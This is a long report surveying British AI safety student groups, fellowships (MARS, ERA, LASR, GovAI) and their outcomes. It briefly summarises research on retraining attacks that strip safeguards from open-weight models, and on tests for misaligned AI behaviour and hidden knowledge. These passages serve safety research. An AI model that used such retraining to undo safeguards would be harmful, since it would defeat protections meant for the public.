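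It is unclear where the MARS V participants met. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told Oxford mathematicians that the sprint week would be in Oxford, but told Purdue students that it would be in Cambridge. The hub offered two weeks, so each city may have hosted one, or one of the notices may have been wrong.

MARS VI is due in December 2026. Applications for the previous winter's round closed on 1 October, so anyone interested should check straight away whether CAISH is still taking applications.

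### A mathematical project

Pablo Villalobos's project for MARS V was about how agents reason about one another, and how the reasoning of small agents combines into the reasoning of a group. One of its tools was the Cartesian frame, which describes an agent by what it can do. A frame lists the agent's options, its environment's options, and the outcome of each pair.

Suppose that two delivery robots reach a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, nothing gets delivered. Each robot is part of the other's environment, so the second robot's table is the first's with the rows and columns swapped.

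The team can also treat the two robots as a single agent whose options are the four pairs of choices. Together the robots can guarantee that exactly one of them goes, which neither can do alone. Including the robots' reasoning would be harder, because the first robot's choice depends on what it expects the second to do, and that depends on what the second expects of the first. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, gives the team general rules for building larger systems from smaller ones.

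A team could try to prove when a safe property of each agent carries over to the group. It might start with two agents and one property, then look for a counterexample with three. A paper with one small theorem and a good counterexample would be a reasonable result for ten weeks. The main danger is that the team spends the summer inventing definitions general enough to cover every case and never proves anything with them.

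### A policy project

Clarissa Koh Cai Lin, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted students to study promises about AI and find out which ones outsiders could credibly monitor and enforce with today's tools. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub gave safety testing, incident reporting and limits on computing power as examples in its notice to Columbia's economists.

A team might first turn each promise into something an inspector could check. Suppose companies agree to notify a regulator before using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. An inspector could estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. With 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company would reach the threshold in about 29 days. That many chips use a lot of electricity and are hard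 to hide, but the company could split the training between sites or claim that the chips were running models for customers.

Incident reports are harder to check. A company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or concealed them, and a regulator would need whistleblowers or access to internal records to find out which. Safety tests are in between, since an auditor can repeat a test but also has to know that the company released the same version of the model.

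The team could finish with a table listing the evidence for each promise, who would collect it and the easiest way to cheat, followed by a short paper recommending which promises a government could rely on now. Students could do all of this without programming, but would need an engineer to check the estimates.

### A finished paper

The clearest example of completed MARS research is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether understanding a model's inner workings makes it possible to write a shorter proof of how well it performs. The paper credits MARS with bringing some of its eight authors together and providing computing and in-person sprints.

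They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to try every possible input. That is manageable here, with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, but a chatbot has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

The researchers then worked out how the models found the answer. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. If the input is 5, 12, 20 and 21, the 21 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 20, so the model answers 21.

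This knowledge let them write much shorter proofs, but with weaker guarantees. Trying every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Splitting the model into its three internal paths and checking each separately took about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A proof that used more of the mechanism took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

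The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Trained models contain many small irregularities that look like random noise. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push the model towards the wrong answer at once. In two of the simplified proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers saw this as a key obstacle to using the method, and it would probably get worse in larger models, which have more parts.

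The paper is careful work on a toy problem, and it shows that a MARS collaboration can lead to serious research. It is probably not typical of what a team produces in one round. The researchers built 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 models, which looks like far more work than four part-time participants could do in ten weeks.

### Checking the publication claims

When CAISH advertised MARS 2.0, it said that earlier participants had published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and as online preprints, which anyone can post without peer review. For MARS 3.0 it added NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and ControlConf, a specialist meeting on AI control. It did not give paper titles with these claims or say whether the papers appeared at the main conferences or their workshops.

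The distinction matters because workshops usually accept shorter and less finished papers than the conferences that host them. A student with a workshop paper has still done something useful, but an employer who knows the field will not treat it as a main-conference paper. "Published at NeurIPS" could describe either kind of paper, so CAISH's claims may be accurate and still give the wrong impression.

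The LASR organisers have been clearer about their papers. In *LASR Labs applications open*, they reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five papers from 2024. They also reported that four of the five groups from 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, another leading conference. The organisers named the workshops that accepted three of the 2023 papers, so readers can check those acceptances. Applicants to MARS could ask CAISH for the same information, or ask a prospective mentor what happened to their last team's paper.

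### How projects fail

Good mentors are hard to find. For the fourth round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) asked prospective mentors to suggest other researchers, especially people in AI security. It has also considered less experienced mentors if they seemed able to lead a project well. In CAISH's experience, a mentor's dedication and clear vision for a project are key to its success.

Even a dedicated mentor may have a deadline at work or go on holiday in August. If the mentor is away for a fortnight, a team that cannot make decisions alone could lose a quarter of an eight-week project. The research manager can keep the team organised, but may not know enough about the subject to tell whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. Before accepting a place, applicants could ask how often the mentor will meet them and who will answer questions when the mentor is away.

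Participants can also leave, which is easier when nobody is paying them. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of dropping out, independently of the others, a team of four would have a 66 per cent chance of keeping everyone to the end. A team of two would have an 81 per cent chance, but one departure would leave the other person with all the work. It helps if at least two people understand each part of the code.

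The most common problem may be choosing too broad a question, because ambitious projects attract both mentors and applicants. One of the 2023 Labs teams kept its work manageable by using GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, to study what models learn from reinforcement learning. The team acknowledged that its results might not hold for larger models. Starting with a small model seems sensible for a first project, since a team can finish the experiment and then repeat it on a larger model if there is time.

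CAISH does not seem to have published how many MARS projects finish. The nearest comparison is with people who stayed on at MATS after its main programme. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75 per cent of them published results in some form, including forum posts and code, and that conferences accepted work from 57 per cent of those who published, or about 43 per cent of the whole group. MARS participants have much less time, so their rate is probably lower. CAISH could replace this guess with figures by listing every project it has started and what became of each.

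## Full-time fellowships in Cambridge, Oxford and London

A MARS participant has at most about 150 hours for a project and has to fit them around a degree or a job. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks has 400 hours, and also gets pay, a desk and colleagues who work full-time on similar problems. For many students, a fellowship is the first chance to find out whether they would like research as a job. It is also where they start competing with people who already have a doctorate or ten years of work experience.

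### How ERA began

The ERA fellowship in Cambridge has the closest ties to the student groups. Nandini Shiralkar founded it in 2021 while studying engineering at the university. It started as the summer programme of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and covered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as AI. In late 2022 the fellowship moved to a separate non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance, and CERI went back to being a student group. ERA said the old name was too easy to confuse with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI.

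The 2023 round had 31 fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants, according to Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). One was writing a doctorate on American nuclear strategy, and others studied climate tipping points or new AI designs. Open Philanthropy gave £661,720 for that year's programme, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023). If ERA spent the whole grant on that round, each fellow cost about £21,000.

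ERA dropped risks other than AI in 2024. When someone asked why under the forum post announcing that year's programme (ERA, 2024), an organiser pointed to Cambridge's AI researchers and to the careers of earlier AI fellows, who accounted for four of the six alumni stories on ERA's website. Two former research managers were sceptical. One, who had looked after the AI governance fellows, replied that the AI fellows had outnumbered the others and had more experience, and that many more jobs had opened up in AI than in nuclear or climate work.

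The other, who had worked on climate change, accepted that AI had more junior openings but wasn't sure that this made the fellowship more useful. AI fellows might have found such jobs anyway, as a few rejected applicants apparently had. Fellows from other fields were less likely to have started working on existential risk on their own, so the fellowship may have made more difference to them. This is a good objection to any programme that picks people already on their way into a field. Even so, the former manager thought the job market supported the switch on balance.

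### ERA, CSER and the university

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has helped the fellowship mainly through individual researchers. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes three projects that its researchers and affiliates supervised. Lalitha Sundaram worked with two fellows on whether companies that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous sequences. Haydn Belfield supervised a study of how flaws in machine learning could cause false alarms in nuclear early-warning systems.

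In 2024 ERA named CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and David Krueger's lab as collaborators. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* (2025) lists only the Leverhulme Centre and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners, so the link with CSER may have weakened. But CSER may just not have been involved in that event, and its researchers may still mentor fellows.

ERA also works with people elsewhere in the university, and the data science centre C2D3 advertised the summer 2026 round. But ERA runs the programme itself, so fellows are unlikely to receive a Cambridge qualification.

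### Ten weeks in Cambridge

The summer 2026 round ran from 6 July to 11 September, according to C2D3's *ERA*. The next is due to run from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Applications closed on 13 September (ERA, 2026), so anyone starting to look now will probably have to wait for the summer.

ERA's *About the Fellowship* gives the winter stipend as £10,000, or about £25 an hour for a 40-hour week. ERA also pays for travel, visas and meals during working hours. Fellows find and pay for their own rooms, although ERA helps them look for housing together. For the previous winter, *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice from Mansoura University in Egypt, gives a salary at a yearly rate of £34,125, or £5,250 for eight weeks, plus free accommodation. The new stipend is worth £344 a week more, so a fellow who finds a room for less than that will be better off.

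There are three tracks: technical safety, governance, and technical governance. Technical governance is about tools that would let a regulator check what AI companies are doing. For example, Joshua Obayomi, a Warwick undergraduate, spent summer 2026 studying whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train a model across several sites, which is harder for a government to monitor. Reinforcement learning may suit small sites because the chips spend much of their time generating answers independently, so they need to exchange data less often.

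The technical track is closer to what students do at ARBOx. Cath Ge-Wang, an Oxford mathematics undergraduate, worked with two UK AISI researchers on tests for misaligned behaviour based on recent incidents in which people lost control of AI systems. Governance fellows in the same round studied criminal liability for AI companies and how British public services could report AI failures.

Each ERA fellow has a mentor, an outside expert who gives feedback in a weekly one-hour call. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ERA chooses the mentor after accepting the fellow, though fellows can suggest names. At MARS, students instead apply to a particular mentor's project. ERA fellows therefore have more freedom to choose a research question, but they accept the place without knowing who their mentor will be.

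A research manager on ERA's staff helps fellows with planning and sometimes with the research. ERA lists seven managers for the AI fellowship, so each would look after four or five of the 30 to 35 fellows. Among them, Jacob Schaal, Christina Krawec and Jake Charnock were fellows in summer 2025, and Jacob Davies was one the following winter. These former fellows know what the ten weeks are like, but a fellow with an unusual technical problem will probably depend on the mentor.

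At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium and hand in something written, such as a policy brief, a working paper or a set of tests with the code. In 2025 ERA also put on more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks, or more than five events a week. Fellows who want to finish a paper will have to miss some of them. ERA offers its top fellows funded full-time positions to continue their work for six months or more, which is probably a more realistic period for a substantial paper.

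### Two papers by fellows

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and retrain it, which makes safety training easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether keeping dangerous material out of the training data helps. They filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They attacked these models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with existing safeguards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with web search would need other protection.

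O'Brien was an ERA fellow in summer 2025, but his biography suggests that much of the work came earlier, under a contract with UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI. In a testimonial in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on the plan for publicising it. The fellow mentions advice to show the work to people at the leading AI companies, which is useful but different from producing the result.

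Gabriel Mukobi, a 2023 fellow, led *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), and CAISH's founder, Hannah Erlebach, was one of his co-authors. The board game Diplomacy rewards players only for conquering territory. *Welfare Diplomacy* also gives them points for keeping fewer armies and looking after their own population. When language models played one another, they mostly kept the peace and scored well overall. But they were easy to exploit, which suggests that an AI system that cooperates with everyone may negotiate poorly against someone who doesn't.

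ERA highlights nine papers by fellows from the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which had 59 fellows in total. Other fellows may also have published papers, or written policy briefs, which journals don't usually publish. Shiralkar told Trinity College that publication was not the programme's main aim.

### Where the alumni went

ERA claims to have supported more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries. The figure of 200 is plausible. ERA expected its total to pass 60 by the end of summer 2023 and has since published biographies of 108 fellows from four rounds, which makes about 170. Its newer programmes in AI security and biosecurity could easily account for the rest. The number of countries is harder to check because the biographies seldom give nationalities.

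ERA names a current institution for 27 alumni, less than 14 per cent of the total. Four are at GovAI, three at UK AISI and two at RAND, and most of the others are at research organisations and think tanks. The list is partly out of date. It lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, for example, but a profile on the same page says she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

Nine of the 27 were in the 2024 round, so the list covers about a third of that year's 28 fellows. According to their biographies in ERA's *Our Fellows*, three of the nine already had a connection to their listed institution. Carson Ezell was an undergraduate at Harvard, where the list still places him. Alejandro Ortega was about to start a placement at Apollo Research. Jai Patel was working with a UK AISI team, unless ERA updated his biography later. The other six could have moved as a result of the fellowship.

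These figures are minimums, because ERA presents the 27 as only some of its alumni in the field. In a testimonial that ERA chose to publish, a 2023 fellow wrote that it was "highly likely" they would not have had their job without the fellowship.

### From one group to the next

Zach Liu followed the route that Cambridge organisers probably have in mind. He helped to run CAISH's student committee for a couple of years while studying computer engineering at Cambridge, took part in ARENA and MARS, and became an ERA fellow in summer 2026. Edward Kembery took a similar route in policy. He did a master's degree in AI ethics at Cambridge and helped to set up CAISH's policy wing, then joined ERA in 2024 and later went to GovAI.

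James Lester, OAISI's president in 2025–26, studied economics at Cambridge, where he helped to bring other people into effective altruism and AI governance. According to ERA, he wrote his thesis on why policy advice can fail when experts disagree about the size of an existential risk. At ERA in 2024 he studied risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less carefully when they feel protected. For instance, an AI company might release a more dangerous model because it trusts its new safeguards. He then moved to Oxford for his master's and joined OAISI.

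Lester's case shows that an economist can take this route without first becoming a programmer. It also shows that fellowships can supply student groups with organisers as well as recruit from them, and that people can take experience gained in Cambridge to Oxford. But he might have led a student group without ERA, since he had been concerned about AI for about two years and had written a thesis on existential risk before he arrived. OAISI records that he has also worked for a think tank, an economic consultancy and a trading firm, any of which could have taught him something about running an organisation. One fellow's success doesn't show how many others left the field.

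Some people end up working for the funder. Catherine Brewer received Open Philanthropy's grant for the OxAI Safety Hub, and a Catherine Brewer, presumably the same person, studied AI and state surveillance as a fellow in 2022. ERA lists her among its alumni as working at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. A grant-maker who has organised a student group will know what such groups need. But the community is small, and applicants and funders often know one another, so funders need clear rules about who judges whose application.

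### Other fellowships a student might consider

LASR Labs, which grew out of AI Safety Hub's programme, suits technical students who want to write a paper in a team. Pivotal, also in London, accepts individual research projects on technical and policy questions.

GovAI is an obvious option for policy students. Its fellows spend three months on a research project in AI governance. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes the programme as open to people early in their careers and to established professionals new to the field. Fellows choose their own topic and have a supervisor from GovAI or its network, according to *Summer Fellowship 2025*. They also attend seminars and meetings where they discuss unfinished work. GovAI began in Oxford, as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford no longer seems to have a fellowship on ERA's scale, so its students mostly have to look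 to Cambridge or London.

MATS divides its programme into streams, each with its own mentors, research agenda and criteria for fellows. MATS's *Stream overview* lists several streams in London for winter 2026, but more in the San Francisco Bay Area. British students who are unable to spend months in California can check where a stream is based before applying.

In the table, a dash marks a detail to check in the programme's latest advert.

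| Programme | Dates | Pay | Hours | Entry level | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer 2026 | 6 July–11 September | — | Full-time, ten weeks | Any career stage | — |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 18 January–26 March | £10,000, including housing | Full-time, ten weeks | Anyone aged 18 or over | About 5% in 2023 |
| GovAI | Summer and winter rounds | — | Full-time, three months | Early career, or professionals new to the field | — |
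| LASR Labs, London | — | — | Full-time | Technical | — |
| Pivotal, London | — | — | Full-time | Technical or policy | — |
| MATS, London streams | Winter 2026 | — | Full-time | Set by each mentor | — |

For most undergraduates, the only realistic choice is ERA's summer round, which fits inside the long vacation. The winter round takes up most of an Oxford or Cambridge term, and ERA expects students to arrange a break from their degree, which could mean losing a year.

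### The competition for places

ERA has been hard to get into from early on. A commenter on its 2022 announcement said it received 650 applications for 24 places that year, an acceptance rate of just under 4 per cent. The 2023 figures imply a rate of about 5 per cent. For winter 2027, ERA planned to interview roughly the top 20 per cent of applicants. If 600 people applied, about 120 would get an interview and around 33 would get a place.

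The same commenter was worried about wasted time, because some people had spent more than five hours on applications to programmes of this kind and heard nothing about what their applications lacked. The commenter suggested a shorter initial form, and feedback for those who only just missed out. A former applicant disagreed that the time was wasted, because writing the proposal had forced them to turn a vague idea into a research question. They admitted that they might be biased, since they had got in. ERA's organisers replied that they had designed the form partly to teach people about the field.

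A student with a half-formed idea may benefit a lot from writing it down, but someone on their fifth application of the year probably won't. ERA now estimates that the first stage takes about two hours. With 600 applicants, the 480 who got no further would together spend about 960 hours on it. Even two lines of feedback to the rejected applicants who came closest would make some of that time more useful.

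Expanding the fellowships would help, but it isn't easy. Each extra fellow needs a mentor for an hour a week, and ERA says only a handful of mentors and organisations do this work. Twenty more fellows, at about £21,000 each, would cost around £420,000 a round.

People who have already done one fellowship or training programme often get a place on another. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, at least six of whom had been on another fellowship or training programme in AI safety or governance. Jazon Szabo, who has a doctorate from King's College London, had completed both LASR and MATS. Selectors would naturally prefer applicants with a record of finishing projects, but this leaves fewer places for students who have only taken an introductory course and who need a place somewhere to build that record.

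### Local students and people from abroad

Undergraduates made up more than 60 per cent of ERA's fellows in 2022, but only about five of the 24 in summer 2026. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a doctor who had taught at a medical school in Los Angeles, a former adviser to Malaysia's economy minister, and people already working at Anthropic and UK AISI.

Across the four rounds with published biographies, about 17 of the 108 fellows were studying at a British university at the time, 12 of them at Oxford or Cambridge. Only about four were Oxford or Cambridge undergraduates. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists one of them, Samuel Ratnam, as being between his first and second years. Counting recent graduates such as Lester and Kembery would raise the British share, but most fellows had studied or worked abroad.

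ERA is therefore mainly an international programme, though it is based in Cambridge. It advertises worldwide and sponsors visas. An international funder might reasonably prefer this, since the strongest candidate for a project on Chinese chip-making is unlikely to be a second-year student at Cambridge. But students who join CAISH or OAISI hoping for a fellowship will get no obvious preference for being local.

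Local students benefit in other ways. In 2024 the fellows worked in the same building as CAISH, so a student could meet thirty visiting researchers over a summer without applying for anything. Students could gain more if CAISH invited a few fellows each round to supervise small projects or read draft applications. The fellows know what a successful application looks like, and most wrote theirs within the past year.

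## Groups at other British universities

Most student AI safety groups at other British universities have no paid staff and no research centre nearby. Volunteers run them alongside their degrees and can usually offer a weekly discussion, a few talks and some advice on what to apply for. One group has a record going back to 2022, but there is little record of others beyond an announcement.

### Imperial and Edinburgh

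Imperial's early group was part of the university's effective altruism society. In 2022 it ran a weekly discussion of AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing or AI. That February, 11 members went on a research retreat to write entries for a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to the people training it. A contest suits a small group because the organisers choose the question, set a deadline and read the entries.

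The group also held a seminar series, with speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and gave away more than 100 books. Much of this depended on one doctoral student, Francis Rhys Ward, who directed the group and later supervised the deception project at AI Safety Hub Labs. He also gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI ethics module. Other groups could copy this, since a lecture in a module reaches students who would not come to a society's evening event.

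Walker's *AI Safety Fundamentals* contains undated notes from an Imperial reading group on the course of the same name. There is no clear sign of a student safety group at Imperial in 2026.

Edinburgh's group has the longest record. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh holds a discussion every Tuesday evening and teaches an introductory course in person, using BlueDot Impact's curriculum. It also lists 19 talks between October 2022 and October 2025. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, gave the first. Later speakers included Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman, who all worked in the United States and so presumably spoke by video. Holding talks by video lets a group invite almost anyone CAISH can.

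The list has an 18-month gap between a talk by Yoshua Bengio in March 2024 and the end of September 2025. The organisers may have graduated, or they may have kept meeting without updating the website. Four talks then followed in three weeks, which looks like the work of a new committee.

### Bristol and Nottingham

Bristol's group, BAISC, used to have one syllabus for everybody. Its site, *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, now lists separate core, technical and policy reading groups. Policy students can therefore skip the technical papers, but somebody has to run all three groups, and the site names only one organiser, Anirdesh Shankar. If each weekly session takes three hours to prepare and lead, the three groups would take nine hours a week. Shankar may have helpers whom the site doesn't mention, but if not, one difficult term could stop all three groups.

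At Nottingham, Zachary Levin runs the technical stream and Lloyd Rhodes the governance stream, according to NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group*. Each stream has its own introductory fellowship, and the governance curriculum is for spring 2026. Rhodes, who writes elsewhere as Lloyd Rhodes Brandon, is taking a part-time master's degree in policy research and concentrating on catastrophic risk from AI. Policy students at Nottingham therefore have a teacher who works on their subject, which is rare in these groups.

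Rhodes Brandon also says NAISI has faculty advisers and a link to the students' union. Advisers can help a group survive because they will probably still be at the university after the founders leave. Rhodes Brandon claims to have "convinced several people to pursue careers in AI safety", but doesn't name them or say whether any has found a job.

The Bristol and Nottingham websites have many of the same headings and a nearly identical note crediting ARENA and BlueDot. One group probably copied the other, or both used the same template. A new group could make its website the same way in an afternoon.

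### Durham

Durham's group is the AI Safety Initiative (Durham AISI), which is separate from the government's UK AISI. It has four organisers, including a treasurer and a secretary, and also lists two doctoral researchers, one in mechanistic interpretability and one in law.

Durham AISI runs a series for beginners called AIS101. Each session is a presentation with long breaks for discussion, and the organisers encourage "dumb" questions. The group's *Our Programs* lists recent topics, including tests of what models can do and the Chinese company DeepSeek's role in US-China relations. People who know more can join reading groups, where Durham AISI promises discussion with specialist doctoral students. Anyone can suggest a paper and briefly introduce it.

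An earlier society, AI Safety Durham, planned a simpler programme of weekly discussions based on a public curriculum on alignment or governance, or both if enough people wanted them. The present group appears to be a relaunch of that society. It makes sense to start with existing readings and write new sessions later, because new organisers seldom know enough to design a course.

Durham AISI says in its students' union entry, *AI Safety Initiative*, that members have published at leading AI and law conferences, taken part in MATS and gone on to study AI ethics at Cambridge, but it gives no names or numbers. The group's two doctoral researchers work on AI and law, so the papers may simply have come from their doctorates.

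### Warwick, Cardiff and St Andrews

At Warwick, the effective altruism society and a general AI society jointly host a seven-week course, advertised in EA Warwick's *Reading Groups*. Everyone starts with the same sessions, then chooses a technical or governance track and can develop a project. The advert gives a deadline of 17 October but no year.

Cardiff's group, AISCU, is an ordinary students' union society with free membership. According to AISCU's *AI Safety Cardiff University*, the group offers talks, discussions, socials and free food, and members can apply for an introductory "Fundamentals Fellowship". Its topics are unusually broad and include AI law and biosecurity.

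At St Andrews, three students founded a safety hub and planned a programme of seven or eight weeks. Ramillon reported the launch in *AI Safety Hub Launched in St Andrews* while the European Union was still working on its AI law, so probably before mid-2024. There seems to be no later record of the hub. Having three founders is better than having one, but they will all leave at the same time if they are in the same year.

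| Group | Programmes | Organisers | Latest activity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial, early group | Paper discussions, seminars, research retreat | One named | 2022 |
| Edinburgh | Weekly discussion, introductory course, talks | Not stated | Talk on 21 October 2025 |
| Bristol | Core, technical and policy reading groups | One named | Undated |
| Nottingham | Technical and governance fellowships | Two | Spring 2026 |
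| Durham | Introductory seminars, reading groups, project advice | Four, plus two doctoral researchers | About October 2025 |
| Warwick | Seven-week course with two tracks | Not stated | An October, year unknown |
| Cardiff | Talks, discussions, introductory fellowship | Not public | Undated |
| St Andrews | Course of seven or eight weeks | Three founders | Launch, probably before mid-2024 |

Only the groups at Edinburgh, Nottingham and Durham show evidence of activity since autumn 2025. The others may be just as active, because students tend to announce events in group chats and on Instagram and forget to update their websites. Anyone interested in one of these groups could ask its organisers when the group last met.

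### General AI societies

Several universities without an obvious safety group have a large general AI society. Imperial's has almost 700 members, according to Watts's *Perfect forum*, and one of its month-long hackathons attracted more than 600 participants. Its members mostly want to build AI programs, use AI better or start companies. A safety organiser could recruit there, and the co-chair told Watts that the society would like to work with other groups. If 5 per cent of the members came to a joint talk and a fifth of those signed up for a reading group, the organiser would have seven people, enough to start the group.

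Warwick's arrangement is probably the easiest to copy. Warwick AI already teaches beginner courses, so its members are used to signing up for something that lasts several weeks. A safety group can also share another society's audience instead of building its own the way OAISI did.

At LSE, the AI Law and Governance Society (AILG) holds events on regulation, ethics and legal careers, and encourages student research. A policy student may find it more useful than a safety reading group, especially for learning about law, but catastrophic risk isn't its main subject. King's has a general AI society, K.A.I., where membership costs £7 or £15. The Kings AI Reading Group, also at King's, covers research on attacks on neural networks and AI policy as well as ordinary machine learning. Its organisers welcome presentations, so a student could present a safety paper there without starting a new group.

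There is no clear public trace of a separate student AI safety group at UCL, Glasgow or Manchester. UCL's AI society was recruiting for 2026–27, and Students' Union UCL's *The Home of Artificial Intelligence at UCL* advertises a hackathon with places for people who don't program. Glasgow's AI society planned an online welcome event for 18 September 2026, which allai.events' *Artificial Intelligence Society Welcome Event* recommended to students curious about AI safety. Glasgow students may also have attended a one-evening discussion of AI risk at the University Union, where Axiom's *AI Risk* recorded 23 attendees, though the hosts may not have been a student society.

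### Starting with very little

A student who wants to start a group can use an existing syllabus. BlueDot's readings and ARENA's exercises are free online, so starting a group mainly requires time. The original Cambridge course took about two and a half hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion a week, or about 32 hours over eight weeks. Whoever leads the discussion has to do the reading beforehand.

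Borrowed readings about AI go out of date quickly, and Durham's organisers probably noticed this when they added a session on DeepSeek. ARENA's exercises are harder to borrow than BlueDot's readings because a beginner whose code doesn't run needs help from someone who has done the exercise before.

One discussion group of four to six people is enough for the first term. The organiser needs a free room and perhaps £15 a week for snacks, or £120 over eight weeks. The usual danger is that people stop coming. If six people start and one in ten drops out each week, fewer than three will be left on average by the eighth week, and a discussion between two people is hard to keep going. It would help to start with eight people and to print the readings for them to read in the session, as OAISI did.

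An organiser who doesn't have time even for this can advertise BlueDot's online course and invite the people who take it to a weekly lunch. That might take only a couple of hours to set up, but the organiser has little control over who takes part.

Students can do AI safety research for the degree projects they already have to complete, at almost no cost to the group. British universities generally count ten hours of work per credit, so a 40-credit final-year project takes about 400 hours, as much as a ten-week ERA fellowship.

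Durham AISI has written a short guide for students choosing a topic. It probably dates from October 2025, because it refers to an international appeal for limits on AI made at the United Nations the previous month. The guide recommends three starting points: a survey of safety problems in language models, a paper on open problems in mechanistic interpretability, and a collection of questions in technical governance. It also suggests getting free advice from Effective Thesis, a mentoring service that can put students in touch with a working alignment researcher. Durham's organisers also offer to help students choose a question.

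They argue that AI safety is a good choice partly because the literature isn't yet overwhelming. That may be true of a narrow question, but a young field also has fewer lecturers who can supervise projects in it. A student whose supervisor doesn't know the subject might do better with a question the supervisor can judge, such as whether small changes to an image fool a classifier. The group should send out the guide before departments collect topic choices, since it is no use to students who have already picked one. It isn't known how many Durham students have used the guide.

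Sending members to outside programmes is the easiest step for a group. Reuben asked organisers to pass on the announcement of the next ERA fellowship because people are more likely to apply when someone recommends it. But ERA accepts only roughly 5 per cent of applicants, so a group with ten applicants would have only about a 40 per cent chance of getting anyone in, even if their chances were independent and average. The ten would also spend around 20 hours in total on the first stage. Durham AISI helps members with applications to ERA, MATS and SPAR, so they have someone to read a draft.

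Remote programmes are especially useful to people far from London or Cambridge. SPAR pairs new researchers with experts for part-time projects, and Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, calls it the largest fellowship on risks from advanced AI. Arcadia Impact ran a remote governance programme for policy students from 1 June to 21 August 2026, in which small teams wrote papers and briefs. It was unpaid and took eight hours a week, 96 hours in total. A group can lose its best organiser to such a programme, because the person who gets a place may have no time left to run the reading group.

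### Money and a second organiser

A group that lasts beyond its first term may want money for speakers or computing. Open Philanthropy used to fund student organisers directly, but in July 2025 Kairos announced that it was taking over. Its Pathfinder fellowship pays for group expenses and gives each organiser an experienced mentor. Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* also lists a stipend for graduate students' time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a partner in California, can act as fiscal sponsor, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*. A fiscal sponsor receives and manages grants on a group's behalf, so students don't need to set up a company.

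The Pathfinder application takes about an hour and includes recording answers to two short questions. The deadline in Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* was 28 July, so anyone who first thought of starting a group at this year's freshers' fair has missed the autumn round. They can still run a reading group on £120 and apply later with that experience.

Money won't help much if only one person knows how the group works. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for potential founders, argues that new groups depend on an "ultra-rare student" who steps up with little guidance. Kairos's numbers for autumn 2025 also suggest that groups depend on individuals. It had 65 fellows at 51 universities, so at least 37 of those universities had only one fellow. A founder could ask the keenest member of the first reading group to lead the second, and sit in to help. This takes longer than leading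 it again alone, but by the end of the year two people know how to lead a reading group.

### London

Students in London have more AI safety organisations nearby than those anywhere else in Britain, but the best known, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), is not mainly for students. LISA is a shared research centre that opened in September 2023. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, wanted to support individual researchers and small organisations that would otherwise work alone. Its early occupants included Apollo Research, BlueDot and ARENA, along with researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and Edinburgh who worked there remotely.

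Residents get a desk they can use at any hour, meals, and help with visas and housing. LISA hosts some short visits for free and charges long-term residents different rates depending on their circumstances, though it encourages people who can't pay to get in touch. It mostly admits residents with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, which rules out nearly all undergraduates.

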